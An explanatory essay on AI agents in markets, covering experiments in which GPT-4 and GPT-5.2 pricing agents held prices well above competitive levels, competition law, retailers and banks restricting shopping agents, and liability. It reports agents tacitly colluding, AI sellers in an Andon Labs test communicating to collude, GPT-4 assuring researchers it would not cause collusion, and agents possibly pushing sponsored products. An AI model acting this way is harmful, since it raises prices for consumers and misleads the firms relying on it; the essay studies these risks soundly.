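Sellers can also let AI set their prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. To test whether such tools would compete, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the other firm.

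The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. In one, they reminded the agent not to undermine profit. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that the firm with the lower price usually sells more. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit reminder. In the table, prices are scaled so that each unit costs $1 to make, and the two theoretical prices follow from the paper's demand formula.

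| Who sets the prices | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms that compete in each round, in theory | $1.47 | – |
| GPT-4, with the hint about lower prices | $1.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, with the reminder about profit | $1.79 | 22% |
| One monopolist that owns both firms, in theory | $1.93 | 31% |

GPT-4 charged more with the reminder than with the hint, and sometimes more than a monopolist would. High prices therefore persist in a much newer model, and a seemingly harmless change in wording can raise or lower them considerably.

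An agent might avoid cutting its price because doing so could start a price war. If both firms charge $1.93, each earns about $34 a round. A firm that cuts its price to $1.66 earns about $41 until the other responds. But if both then drop to the competitive price, each earns about $22. The firm would have gained $7 once and then lost $12 in every later round.

The agents' notes suggest this fear played a part. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged about 4 cents more than it had originally. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, it charged about 4 cents less. These changes are small next to a gap of 20 cents or more, though each covered only a single round.

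The fear also seems exaggerated. When one agent cut its price by 10 cents, its rival typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, even with the wording that produced the stronger reaction. A large cut might provoke a bigger response, but one this mild would not deter a well-informed firm. When one firm got the hint about lower prices and the other got the reminder about profit, the first charged less and earned more.

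This gives some hope that competition would bring the high prices down, since each firm has a reason to try more aggressive instructions. Real markets also usually have more than two sellers, which makes high prices harder to sustain. But prices were still 15% too high when both firms had the hint. And if customers' agents accept the first offer they get, a firm gains fewer customers by cutting its prices, so it has less reason to cut them.

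### What competition law can reach

US federal law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but each may independently charge a high price. Two petrol stations, for example, can legally watch each other's signs and both keep their prices high. Two shopkeepers who separately ask the same chatbot to set their prices have not agreed on anything either, and they may not know that the chatbot is keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into collusion, it replied that it would not.

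The Justice Department has been trying to show that using software does not excuse collusion. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, a senior official in charge of criminal competition cases, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) sums up his message as a rule that firms may not knowingly use an algorithm to do what they could not legally do by simple agreement. But Mondaq's *Old Crime New Code* points out that prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors had agreed.

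An agreement between competitors is easier to identify when they share a pricing system. The US Department of Justice has argued that the strictest rules against price-fixing can apply to competitors that jointly use one algorithm, even if they do not always use it in the same way. In November 2025 it settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement bars RealPage from using real-time, detailed pricing data, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*.

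Criminal law is less settled. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*, no court has tested how it applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 case ended in a plea deal, but the online sellers in that case had agreed on their prices and used software to carry out the agreement.

None of this covers the two shopkeepers who separately ask a chatbot for help. Banning particular words from the instructions probably wouldn't work, because Fish and colleagues found that ordinary phrases can raise prices. A better approach might be to require large firms to test a pricing agent in a simulated market before using it, and to change it if prices stay well above the competitive level. The rule would need some tolerance for error, since nobody knows the exact competitive price of a real product.

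Agents that collude by communicating may be easier to catch because their messages leave a record. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which AI sellers could communicate and used this to collude. Courts may still disagree about whether two machines can make an agreement.

### Few people let agents buy

So far, AI agents do little buying and selling in real shops. The payment company Stripe, whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to people's money, recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. It had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. The agents' orders equal about 0.05% of that earlier total.

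Stripe's figures do not cover every shop. Its head of economic research said the technology was only three months old and people who tried it seemed to come back. But most people seem to want AI to advise them rather than buy for them. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Amazon's shopping assistant supported an estimated $12 billion in extra sales in 2025, or about $33 million a day, which is more than Stripe's agents handled over the whole weekend.

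Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents. The television shopping company QVC lets them complete purchases. The fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). If a shopper chooses a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket.

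In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*.

Amazon's stated concerns are reasonable, since an agent with someone's password can do a lot of damage. But Amazon also has a commercial motive, because a shopper who uses Muse sees Meta's recommendations instead of Amazon's. Shahidi and colleagues write that outside agents benefit from product listings and reviews they did not pay for, but that a platform that excludes them may be trying to keep customers from comparing prices elsewhere. One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon, though its views are the authors' own.

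### Who pays for a mistake?

Banks have also been discouraging customers from using agents. In October 2026, they detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). The following month, several major US banks warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). The warnings also cover agents that get hacked (Collins, 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*).

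A bank's warning does not determine who is legally liable. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Liability affects how far people need to trust an agent. By Coleman's rule, someone should delegate a purchase only if the chance that it goes well exceeds loss ÷ (gain + loss). Suppose using an agent to buy a kettle saves Ana £5 worth of time, and returning a wrong purchase would take £5 worth of trouble. She should use the agent if it succeeds more than half the time, and the agents in Visa's test would just meet that threshold. But if a failure could cost her £400 that the bank won't refund, the agent has to succeed about 99% of the time. She might sensibly ask it for a recommendation and buy the kettle herself.

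### Where the trust goes

A shopper who buys through an agent has less need to judge the seller, because the agent can read the reviews and compare the terms. But she has to trust whoever made the agent. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists some of the things she cannot see, such as whether the agent found the best offer, whether it has an incentive to promote sponsored products, and whether it keeps her information private. Meta, for example, offers Muse for free and hopes to cover the cost with fees on the purchases Muse makes, so Meta has a reason to want a sale even when the best advice would be to buy nothing.

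Buyers have shifted their trust from sellers to intermediaries before. Most people who buy carrots in a supermarket know nothing about the farmer, and many buy from unknown websites because their card company will refund them if the goods never arrive. Markets also let people trade without agreeing on their reasons, so a shopping agent displaces less conversation than an agent on a debate forum. Unknown sellers could benefit if agents judged goods on their merits rather than favouring famous brands.

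Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that people bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform lends its customers. A platform's own agent is easy to use and has detailed information about the shop, but it may steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. An outside agent can compare shops, unless the shops block it. If most large retailers follow Amazon in blocking outside agents, shoppers will have to rely on each shop's agent for advice about that shop's goods, which is little different from trusting the seller.

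One advantage large agent makers have over small sellers is that they can't easily start again under a new name. A company with a billion users would lose a great deal if people caught it taking secret payments from shops. But failures damage a company's reputation only if people notice them, and in Project Deal the people with weaker agents hardly noticed that they got worse prices.

So far, people seem to trust AI with some of their shopping research but with little of their money. About 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, according to PYMNTS, yet people still completed 59.7% of their most recent AI-assisted purchases on Amazon's own website. Payment firms are trying to close this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent make payments. The customer sets limits on these payments, which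 cap the loss from a mistake but don't make mistakes less likely.

Agent makers could go further and refund purchases that do not match what the customer asked for. This would be a costly signal of reliability. On a $50 purchase, refunds would cost the maker an average of $1 if its agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, but $21.50 if it gets 43% wrong, as the agents in Visa's test did. Some customers would claim refunds dishonestly, so the maker would also have to decide how far to trust them.
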